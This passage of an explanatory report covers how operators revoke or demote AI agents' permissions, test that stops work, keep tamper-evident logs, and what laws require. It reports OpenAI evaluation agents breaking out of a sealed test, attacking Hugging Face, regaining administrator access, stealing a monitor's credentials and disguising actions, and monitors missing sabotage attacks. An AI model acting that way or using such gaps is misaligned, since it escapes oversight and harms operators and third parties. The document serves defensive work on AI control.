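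Short tokens also have drawbacks. The retailer's agents would renew their tokens 1.44 million times a day instead of 144,000, and would depend more heavily on the login service. If agents renew only when a token expires, a one-minute login outage locks out about 100 of the 500 agents with 300-second tokens, and all 500 with 30-second tokens. Microsoft experimented with shorter tokens and found that they made its services less reliable "without eliminating risks". The benefit may also be smaller than it looks, because some services accept a token for a while after it expires to allow for differences between computers' clocks. With five minutes' grace, a 30-second token works for 330 seconds, and the worst case rises from 120 refunds to 720.

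The retailer could instead have the payment service ask the login service about every refund. According to ERNW, Microsoft doesn't offer such checks because an extra message for every request would add too much overhead. At two refunds a second the overhead is small, so the retailer could check each refund this way and use tokens for order lookups. An outage of the login service would then halt refunds immediately.

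### Warning the services directly

Login services can also notify other services of a change as soon as it happens. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a common format for these messages, and the OpenID Foundation has approved it as a final specification. One kind of message reports that somebody has ended a session. Another reports new details for a token and could therefore carry a demotion. In one example, the holder's role becomes "ro-admin", presumably an administrator with read-only access.

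The messages don't include a deadline for acting on them. In the specification's examples, the login service issues its message 168 seconds after the event. Those times are illustrative, but at the retailer the same delay would let 336 refunds through before the payment service received the warning.

Microsoft's version is called continuous access evaluation. For a short list of urgent events, such as disabling an account or revoking a user's sessions, Microsoft aims to respond almost immediately but says this can take up to 15 minutes. A group membership change is not on the list and can take up to a day. This matters for demotion because an operator may lower an agent's permissions by moving its account to another group. The table applies Microsoft's figures to the retailer, with the same 30 seconds for detection and decision.

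| Reason the old permission survives | Longest delay | Refunds that get through, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about an urgent event is on its way | 15 minutes | 1,860 |
| Ordinary token has not expired | 1 hour | 7,260 |
| Change of group has not reached the service | 1 day | 172,860 |

Microsoft advises administrators who want a group change to apply sooner to revoke the user's sessions, which forces a new login. The retailer should change the level first and then revoke the session. If it revoked the session first, an agent could log in again before the level changed and receive another token at "act alone".

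ERNW's researchers tested Microsoft's system from outside by requesting tokens for hundreds of Microsoft services and looking for a marker that shows support for continuous access evaluation. They found it in 33 of the 740 tokens they could read, or about 4.5%. Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and digital keys, showed no sign of support. Even when a service supports continuous access evaluation, the software that requests a token can ask for an ordinary one, so an operator has to check the tokens its agents use. Microsoft's sign-in records show which logins were covered. In Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026), the administrator of a small organisation counted 38 covered logins in a month, across three applications.

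The researchers also triggered eight kinds of event and sent a request every ten seconds until the service refused one. SharePoint and Teams usually refused within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, the email service, often took up to five minutes, even after an administrator had explicitly revoked the sessions. These delays are all within Microsoft's 15-minute limit. But ERNW repeated each measurement only three times, and by the formula for runs of passes, three successes are compatible with a system that misses its limit 63% of the time. The test also ended at the first refusal, so it can't show whether another server would still have accepted the token.

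Microsoft lets tokens covered by the system last up to 28 hours because it expects a warning to end them sooner. In ERNW's test, only seven of the 33 services issued tokens that long. If a warning never arrived, a token that long would allow more than 200,000 refunds.

Most of this evidence concerns people's accounts. SailPoint's product guide *Continuous Access Evaluation* describes the same mechanism for a software account, which is closer to a refund agent. When somebody disables the account, any long job in progress fails, although the guide gives no times for this.

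### When changes arrive in the wrong order

Zanzibar checks permissions for Google services such as Drive and YouTube. In a 2019 paper, its engineers describe the "new enemy" problem. For example, Alice removes Bob from the list of people who can read a folder, then asks Charlie to add new documents to it. If a server checks the new documents against the old list, Bob can read them, even though he lost access before Charlie added them.

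Google solves this problem by storing a time marker with each new version of a document. When someone asks to read that version, the server must use a permission list at least as recent as the marker. For older documents it can use a slightly outdated list, which is faster. The retailer faces the same problem if a manager demotes an agent and then releases 300 disputed refunds into the shared queue. Each refund could carry the version number of the permission list in force when it joined the queue, and the payment service would have to use that version or a later one.

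Messages can also arrive out of order. Suppose a manager restores an agent at 10:00 and demotes it again at 10:05, but the first message doesn't reach one server until 10:06. If that server applies whichever message arrived last, it keeps the agent at "act alone" indefinitely, and waiting for tokens to expire won't help. The server needs to compare the times of the two changes and ignore the older one. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's format has a field for this time, but the sender may leave it out.

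### Four kinds of evidence

An operator can collect four kinds of evidence that a permission change worked. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration record | Somebody, or a rule, ordered the change and the database accepted it | Caches, old tokens and servers that never received the change |
| Log of allowed and refused requests | An enforcement point refused particular requests | Enforcement points without a log; agents that requested nothing |
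| Probe, a harmless attempt at an action | That action fails now, on this server, with this token | Other servers, tokens and routes |
| Observation of the effect by an outside party | Unapproved payments have stopped | Why they stopped, and whether they could start again |

A log with no refunds from a single agent is weak evidence that the change took effect, because the agent may have had none to pay. The operator can use a probe, as in the test on 25 agents, instead of waiting for a customer to request a refund.

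The retailer's bank is the best observer of the effect because it sees the payments and doesn't run the agents. If the retailer demotes all 500 agents, payments should fall from 120 a minute to about 20, the most its ten clerks can approve. If the demotion missed the 40 agents at the second hosting company, the bank would see about 30 a minute. A single missed agent would add only one payment every four minutes, too few to notice in the total, so the finance department has to match each payment to a clerk's approval. Some payments leave overnight, so the bank's evidence is complete only the next day.

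The bank can confirm that the payments stopped, but they may have stopped because the payment service crashed. The operator still needs the other, weaker records to help establish the cause.

### Why one probe is not enough

A dummy refund may fail because the demotion works, or because the service is down, the request contained an error or the test account has reached its spending limit. So the tester needs a second probe that should succeed and differs from the first only in whether it is permitted. After a demotion to "act with approval", the tester sends two dummy refunds that are identical except that only one has a clerk's approval. The approved refund should succeed and the other should fail.

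| Without approval | With approval | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Accepted | The demotion is in force on this server |
| Refused | Refused | The service is down, or the agent has lost every permission |
| Accepted | Accepted | The demotion has not taken effect |
| Accepted | Refused | The approval check is faulty |

Web services normally return different codes for a forbidden request and a breakdown, and the tester should record these codes. The codes can't replace the second probe, because a badly configured server may return "forbidden" for everything.

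The tester should try the unapproved refund with both the agent's old token and a new one issued after the demotion. A test with only the new token can pass immediately while the agent keeps using its old one, which may still permit the refund. Once the old token expires, it will fail for approved refunds too, so the tester should use the new token to confirm that an approved refund still succeeds.

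Caches can mislead a tester in a similar way. If the test agent has been idle, the payment service has no cached permission level for it, so the service looks up the new level and refuses the refund. A busy agent demoted at the same moment may still get a refund approved, because the service cached its old level a minute earlier. The test agent should therefore make ordinary requests right up to the demotion.

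Suppose the payment service runs on eight servers, one of which has missed the change, and each request goes to a server at random. A single probe then has a seven-in-eight chance of reaching a working server, and the retailer would need 23 probes for a 95% chance of finding the faulty one. If the retailer can address each server directly, eight pairs of probes cover them all. It should repeat them until the longest cache and token lifetimes have passed.

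### Restored and delegated permissions

Withdrawing a permission late lets harmful refunds go out, and granting one late keeps customers waiting. According to Microsoft, when an administrator disables an account and immediately re-enables it, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise that it is enabled, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. If the retailer's order system recognised the restored agents after 15 minutes and its payment service after 40, the agents would spend 25 minutes picking up orders they couldn't finish.

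Restoring an agent's permissions also requires two probes. The newly permitted action must succeed, and one just beyond the limit must still fail. If the retailer again lets an agent send refunds of up to $50 without approval, the tester could try $49 and $51. Without the $51 attempt, the tester wouldn't notice if the agent had been given unlimited authority by mistake.

Permissions that an agent has passed on are harder to trace. *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), a press release from Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, reports that 97% of 900 surveyed technology leaders run agents that call other agents. Under the OAuth standard, cancelling one token may also cancel others that came from the same original permission, depending on the login service's policy. A helper agent with its own separate permission would keep working.

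Delegation can also extend an old permission beyond a single token's lifetime. If a refund agent obtains a five-minute token for a helper just before its own five-minute token expires, and the helper does the same for a second helper, the permission lasts almost 15 minutes. To prevent this, the login service should never issue a helper a token that expires after the requesting agent's token or grants a permission that agent no longer has. To test both rules, the retailer can have a test agent start a helper before the demotion, then probe with the helper's token after the demotion.

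### Records that reveal tampering

All this evidence ends up in records, and an employee who made a mistake might want to edit them. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data gives a different code. Each entry in the log gets a hash calculated from the entry and the hash before it:

hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

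If someone changes the entry for 14:02, its hash and every later hash no longer match. But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate them all, so the retailer has to regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor. If anyone then changes an entry that hash covers, the recalculated hash won't match the auditor's copy.

To check one entry in a chain, the auditor has to recalculate every hash that follows it. A Merkle tree makes this check faster. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one root hash remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the retailer supplies one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree. For a day's 172,800 refund decisions, 18 hashes are enough.

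Certificate Transparency is a set of public logs of the certificates that identify websites. The logs use Merkle trees, which let anyone check that a certificate is in a log and that today's log still contains yesterday's entries unchanged. A dishonest log operator could show different logs to different people, so observers have to compare the root hashes they receive.

These methods can show that nobody altered a record, but the record may have been false from the start. If a faulty payment server writes "refused" and then pays the refund, the chain preserves the false entry. The chain also can't reveal a refund that the server never recorded. The bank's figures can reveal both errors, so the retailer needs them however well it protects its own log.

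### What an auditor should receive

Suppose the retailer's monitor demotes one agent, number 217, on a Thursday afternoon. An auditor who arrives a month later should be able to establish what happened without relying on anyone's memory. In Gravitee's survey, only one organisation in eight could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier. The file might contain the following:

| Item | Entry for agent 217 |
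|---|---|
| Reason | Three refunds without a matching return in one hour, with the monitor's data |
| Order | Written rule, 14:00:30, from "act alone" to "act with approval"; name of the manager responsible for the rule |
| Enforcement points | All eight payment servers and the harness, with the time each applied the new level |
| Old tokens | One, which expired at 14:03:10 |
| Helpers | One, demoted at 14:00:31, with its own probe results |
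| Probes | Unapproved refund refused with old and new tokens on all eight servers by 14:03:20; approved refund accepted with the new token |
| Last unapproved refund | $38 at 14:02:05, 95 seconds after the order |
| Waiting work | Two queued refunds, both held for a clerk |
| Bank's figures | Payments up to the next morning, sent directly to the auditor and matched to approvals |
| Log | The entries, with proof that they match a root hash the auditor received that afternoon |
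| Gaps | One payment server recorded nothing between 14:01 and 14:02 |

The manager's name is included because technical records don't show who was responsible. Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that current protocols can show that an agent was technically authorised, but not what legal authority it acted under or who is answerable for it.

The $38 refund went out after the demotion order but before the old token expired. A file that contained only the configuration record would date the demotion to 14:00:30 and omit this payment. The auditor can also use the bank's figures to check whether any money left during the minute missing from one server's log.

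### What companies say they can do

In the October 2026 Gravitee survey of technology leaders in the United States and Britain, only 6% said they could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour, though 58% had already had to revoke an agent's access during a live incident. Only 17% give each agent its own identity, and without one it is hard to cut off a single agent.

Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) reports much more favourable results. Okta, which sells login services, surveyed 306 security executives in six countries. Of these, 26% said they could revoke an agent's access within minutes, and another 55% said within hours. The difference between 26% and Gravitee's 6% is far too large to be chance, but the two companies surveyed different kinds of people in different countries. Security executives may know more about their controls than other technology leaders, or may be more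 inclined to defend them. Cequence Security found that 32% could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, which is a stricter requirement than revoking access.

All three companies sell products for this problem, and their figures come from respondents' reports about their own organisations. None describes a test that measured how long a real agent kept its access after a respondent revoked it. An executive who can change an agent's setting in two minutes could honestly answer "within minutes", even if the agent's old token kept working for another hour.

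## What have AI developers shown about their own stops?

The companies that build AI models have sometimes had to stop their own systems in public, and those stops are better evidence than survey answers. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from all their users, and in July OpenAI shut down agents that had attacked another company. In most of the rest of the public record, developers describe stops they have or plan to build. Outsiders have tested how models respond when told to stop and how well one developer's monitoring withstands an attacker. As of December 2026, no outsider appears to have published a test of a developer's whole stop, from the alarm to the shutdown of the last running copy.

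### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including Anthropic employees. Perez reports that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes' notice.

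This stop took place on a live system with real users, at short notice and on somebody else's order, conditions that no test on a copy can match. It stayed in effect until the end of June, when Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the known bypass and began restoring access in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

The stop was much broader than the order, as it would be at a retailer whose agents all share one key. Developers could test for this weakness with a dry run in which someone names a group, such as the users in one country or the customers of one reseller, and staff try to list its accounts within 90 minutes. If they can't, their only stop is one that affects everybody, and they may hesitate to use it.

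The withdrawal didn't test a stop against a system that resists. Customers reach these models through an online service, so closing the service cut off their access regardless of what the models would have written. The withdrawal also didn't show what happened to agents that customers had built on Fable 5. Some may have halted halfway through a job, and a harness that switches to a second provider would have continued with a different model. Customers could see that their requests failed, but not whether any copy was still running inside Anthropic.

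The time to effect would run until the last successful request to either model. The time of that request doesn't appear to be public, and a 90-minute deadline is not the same measure.

### How long OpenAI took to stop its agents

The July incident was a harder case because the agents were already working around OpenAI's limits. In this hacking test, which OpenAI had meant to seal off from the internet, some 1,200 agents shared a message board and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. The nonprofit METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. Responders therefore had to either identify which agents to stop or stop them all.

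OpenAI published its own account on the same day in August, with a timeline of what its staff noticed and did. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The agents' activity continues |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to the evaluation | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
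| 5 July | After an internal software store fails, responders find that agents had gained control of it | OpenAI takes the store offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumes the evaluations, and agents reach the internet again just after midnight |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops the intrusion without knowing its source |
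| 19 July, 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises another alert | Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face | It blocks the evaluation from running at all |
| 23 July | | Staff report that all work using this family of models has shut down |
| 29 July | Staff find another version from the same family | They shut it down |

On 27 June the monitoring tool worked and the responders correctly identified where the activity came from, but the decision about how to respond was wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on, and OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. The decision was probably harder than it looks now. An evaluation of hacking skills is meant to produce suspicious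 activity, so an alert about agents scanning the network may have looked like the test going as planned. An alert about unmatched refunds at a retailer would be much less ambiguous.

OpenAI stopped the evaluations on 5 July, rebuilt the software store and closed the routes it knew about. The leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet understand that the agents had been communicating, and the evaluations restarted two days later. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. This supports Lu's rule that operators should review saved material before a restart.

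Hugging Face had less information than OpenAI but acted sooner. By the time OpenAI got in touch about the agents, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials the agents had acquired. Replacing a credential works no matter who is using it, so the company didn't need to identify the attacker first. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know during the attack that its agents were responsible.

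It is unclear how much of the attack Hugging Face's defences ended. METR found that many of the agents' runs finished early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine, and that activity on the message board fell sharply towards the end of the next day. The defences, the end of the runs or both could have caused this fall. Either way, Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, and six days later agents were breaking into OpenAI's.

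On 19 July, responders first tried to stop the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, agents created an administrator account and obtained credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. An operator can't fully rely on a monitor once the agents it watches have its credentials. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, an agent completed the task OpenAI had set.

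Staff reported the whole family of models shut down on 23 July, but six days later they found another version handling little traffic. This was much like the failure with the 40 forgotten agents at the second hosting company. People who look for heavy use can easily miss such a copy. Staff might have found it sooner by comparing the list of stopped work with a separate list of every saved copy of the model.

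No outsider has publicly confirmed these containment times. METR's work did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI says it brought in advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. OpenAI's account is believable partly because much of it is unflattering. But it concerns research models that ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products, and it gives little direct evidence about how quickly the company could stop an agent that customers use.

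### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Since the incident, OpenAI has expanded a system in which AI monitors read other models' actions and chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

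The new rule makes pausing the default when people are unsure. The run on 27 June continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it, but under the rule it would have continued only if somebody had shown the alert to be false. For the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, five hours before responders acted and before any of the agents' later steps that day in OpenAI's timeline.

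This comparison assumes that the alert would have counted as severe, that the people paged would have answered, and that a pause would have taken effect at once. OpenAI was still working on ways to make the last two assumptions safer, including a way to end evaluations automatically if paged staff don't respond within a short time and a company-wide tool that halts evaluations by type of work, agent or task. Axios quotes OpenAI's goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", so in these accounts stopping an evaluation still depends on staff responding to a page.

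OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is useful evidence about detection, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring knowing what had happened, and other kinds of trouble may be harder to catch. It is weak evidence about stopping, because responders already had an alert two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it. The records that such monitoring relies on may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale.

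OpenAI could test the rule with a harmless script that imitates a misbehaving agent. It could run the script at three in the morning, without warning the responders, and record when somebody answers the page, when that person orders a pause and when the script takes its last action. In a second test, nobody would answer the page, which would show whether the automatic shutdown works. OpenAI would also need to count false alarms, since frequent ones would tempt staff to dismiss alerts.

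In the same report, OpenAI argues that establishing security guarantees once is not enough because live environments change quickly. It is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work, and AI agents that attack those controls. These plans are sensible, but they mostly concern the barriers around its agents. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a result for the stop itself, such as the time from a planted alert to the end of all activity.

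### Stops that other companies describe

Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, it lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and it blocks the credentials that the agent needs. Anthropic lacked this precision in June. MuleSoft also claims that the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. A buyer could test that claim with a scripted agent that ignores every order and tries each of its old credentials, preferably including one that MuleSoft's software didn't issue.

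Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has made the most specific claim about a drill. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, surveyed AI companies for an eight-company edition of its safety index. Z.ai answered that it had run at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the previous 12 months. It also reported having a written emergency plan with a trigger threshold, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster.

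Z.ai also said it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and could quickly restrict particular abilities, such as web browsing, everywhere, which would be a form of demotion. Twelve hours is half the time OpenAI took to restore the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025, but at the retailer's rate, 86,400 refunds would go through in that time. A company that depends on a 12-hour rollback therefore needs a faster way to halt or restrict the system in the meantime.

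These answers are self-reported, and a "drill or simulation" might have been anything from a discussion around a table to a shutdown of the live service. The Institute's summary omits what Z.ai stopped, how long it took and what went wrong. Still, no other company in that comparison reported as much. The Institute found no public plan for keeping control of a misbehaving model at six of the eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and found an early sketch without technical details at Google DeepMind.

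Some of those six had published relevant safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for example, suggested that the company could have an AI monitor supervise agents, require people to approve their actions, and log every action in a database nobody can edit. These measures could detect or block a harmful action, but none would halt every copy of a model.

### What outsiders have examined

According to Axios, Anthropic has focused more on testing whether its monitors detect sabotage than on automatic shutdown. When a monitor detects something, the system can flag it, delay risky actions and alert a person. In a report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described running 40 purpose-built simulated attacks through monitoring ten times each. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and detected only eight every time.

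Anthropic reported catching 50% of malicious behaviour, which presumably counts every attack that the monitors caught at least once. In a real attack, the monitor may get only one chance. Of the 40 attacks, the monitors caught 8 every time and 12 sometimes, which must mean between one and nine times out of ten for each of the 12. The average chance of catching an attack on a single attempt was therefore between (8 + 12 × 0.1)/40 and (8 + 12 × 0.9)/40, or between 23% and 47%. A stop that depends on such an alarm will fail in more than half of attacks like these, even if the rest of it works perfectly. Real sabotage might be easier or harder to spot than these attacks, which were designed to be difficult.

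METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. This is the closest thing in the public record to an outside test of a developer's safety mechanism, and it shows why such tests are useful, since Anthropic presumably didn't know about those weaknesses. But it tested only the monitoring, so it doesn't show how long Anthropic would take to halt an agent after a correct alarm. Experiments on whether models obey a stop request, such as *ShutdownMod*, don't show this either, because they test the model's behavior and not the company's response.

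Other outsiders have assessed what companies publish. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to 3 June, before both the withdrawal and the Hugging Face incident. They found that safety frameworks sometimes did not make clear who had the authority to decide. At Google DeepMind, it remained unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. A company can have this gap in the second link of the chain, the decision to act, even if its technical controls are excellent.

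The grades provide little information about stops, because only a few of the index's 37 indicators concern emergency response or control. Z.ai received an F for existential safety, which includes internal monitoring and control, although the Institute credited the company with some meaningful infrastructure for responding to incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+ in that part, mostly for work unrelated to whether they can switch a model off.

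According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*, Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that studies safety practices at AI developers, found that few of the leading developers had published a plan for shutting down a model that resists human control. SecureWorld wrongly dates the Hugging Face breach to late August, so its summary deserves some caution, but the finding agrees with the Institute's. Both assessments count only published plans, so they leave out any good plans that companies keep private and don't show whether night staff have ever tried the published ones.

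As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published the results of a live stop drill. Some may well have run drills privately, as Z.ai says it has. Developers have reason to keep the details private, since a full account could show an attacker, or a future model trained on it, which systems a stop does not reach. But a company could withhold the method and still publish how many agents were running, when the stop was ordered, when the last action occurred and how many agents the order missed.

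## What do laws and bills require, and who checks?

A government could make AI developers run stop drills and report the results, but most AI laws and policies don't yet require a stop. Perez examined forty from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stop requirements in seven. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what data to preserve or when the system may restart. Such a survey can include voluntary guidance, so seven in forty is not the share of AI laws that require a stop.

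Even a binding requirement may achieve little if it only makes companies have an emergency stop. It must also specify whether anyone has to test the stop, who sees the result and what happens if the stop fails.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. High-risk is a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. The retailer's refund agents probably aren't in this category, though an AI system that sorted its job applicants would be.

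Perez objects that the requirement leaves hard questions open, including who may stop the system, what counts as a safe state and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Suppose the retailer's staff stop the hiring system after it has rejected 400 of 1,000 applicants. Article 14 doesn't settle whether a safe state means leaving those rejections in place or holding them until a person reviews them.

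The Act requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to test high-risk systems before selling them. These tests should cover the stop, since the Act requires one, but the Act sets no schedule for retesting it. A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but an ordinary weekly update may not count as one. Providers of most hiring and credit systems assess their own compliance, and regulators can demand the documents. A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

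The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Technical standards could add a schedule of stop tests before those dates.

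### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal law designed for stopping AI systems. When the government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, it used export controls. An executive order on AI, signed a week earlier, does not settle who may require a company to halt a model, as Perez points out.

Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. Congress had not passed it when Perez wrote in October. The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write a rule requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down.

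The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures for cases where there is credible evidence of a serious risk. These include slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The rule could therefore cover demotion and rollback as well as stops.

The bill does not require routine drills, though the Secretary's rule might. If the rule does not either, a company's emergency stop might not be fully tested until the first emergency, as happened with the backup system on the Deepwater Horizon.

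The checks after an emergency are much stronger. If the Secretary decides that a serious incident has occurred and orders a company to act, the company must confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must then verify this through an audit, an on-site inspection, system data or another forensic review. The company must also preserve the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and its operating data, so investigators would have evidence beyond the company's own account.

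Under one clause, a company does not violate the Act if it corrects a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it. This rewards quick repairs but weakens the incentive to test beforehand, because the 30 days begin only at discovery. A company that never tests its stop could have an undiscovered fault for years without breaking the law. Read literally, the clause even covers a stop that fails after the Secretary has ordered it, if the cause is a technical defect and the company fixes it within 30 days, long enough for the retailer's 40 forgotten agents to make about 415,000 refunds.

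The government might also learn little from any drills companies run. The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires companies to report incidents within 15 days, such as a model sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down. But it excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", so a company would not have to report a model that resisted shutdown during a drill. Companies may test more honestly if bad results stay private, but the officials who order shutdowns would not know which stops had failed.

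The exclusion could also cause disputes over whether a real attack counts as testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, which a lawyer could describe as structured testing. Another lawyer could reply that the test effectively ended when the agents reached the open internet. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which favours the second argument, but it doesn't define "other structured testing".

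A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and up to $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its models takes in over $20 million a day, so a complete shutdown could cost it more in lost sales than the largest fine for refusing. This comparison leaves out the computing costs the company would save and the damage to its reputation. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, which may be a greater threat than the fine.

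A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The public would probably see very little of this, because the bill exempts the companies' nonpublic information from freedom-of-information requests. Congress would receive a report after each order.

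### From a vetoed bill to a new plan in California

California nearly required an emergency stop two years earlier. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers, before training certain powerful models, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". It would also have required annual audits and reports of incidents within 72 hours, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, not that it required a way to shut them down.

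California's SB 53, signed in 2025, relies on transparency. Developers of the most powerful models must publish their safety plans, but the bill prescribes no particular standards for those plans, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in New York and Illinois as also centring on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A developer may be able to comply with such a law without ever running a stop drill, as long as its plan does not promise one.

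Newsom returned to the idea of a stop after the summer's incidents. On 18 September, he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which told officials to study whether the state could require a "kill switch" for the most advanced models. An independent verification organisation would check "on an ongoing basis" that the switch worked. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order did not itself require companies to install a switch.

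A law that Newsom signed the same month covers independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that assess AI systems for safety. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming one, so an approved organisation probably could not check an emergency stop before the middle of that year.

In November, the study produced a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, written by California's Government Operations Agency with advice from the state's emergency office and four outside experts. The report recommends that companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

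Published accounts differ on how strict the test requirement would be. Jefferson Public Radio reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, describes a tested shutdown procedure that an independent evaluator checks. He adds that companies would have to look for ways the shutdown could fail, such as a model resisting it, a model copying itself elsewhere, or outsiders gaining access to the controls.

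Only Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic news article, describes the tests as periodic. It also reports that companies would plan shutdowns with their cloud providers, and that the plans would cover halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Such plans would cover more than a switch that only closes the service to customers, which could leave training and agents running.

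The legislature would still have to decide how often companies must test, whether they must test the live system, and whether a major change to the model, the harness or the hosting requires a new test. Even if a stop passed every quarterly test, four passes a year would be too few to establish that it is reliable.

The state itself could order a shutdown only in narrower circumstances. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. Wiblin and Al Bayan both describe this as a power for cases in which the company has not acted. California could therefore intervene before any harm occurred, whereas the federal bill's emergency power begins only after an incident.

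Evaluators would have to give the state their full findings. Wiblin reports that a company would have to prove it was complying, and if it could not, a court could allow it to continue developing its models only if it provided that proof. For a company racing its competitors, that could be a much stronger threat than a daily fine.

| Measure | Must a stop exist? | Must anyone test it? | Who sees the result? | What follows from failure? |
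|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Before sale, with no schedule afterwards | The provider, and regulators who ask | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
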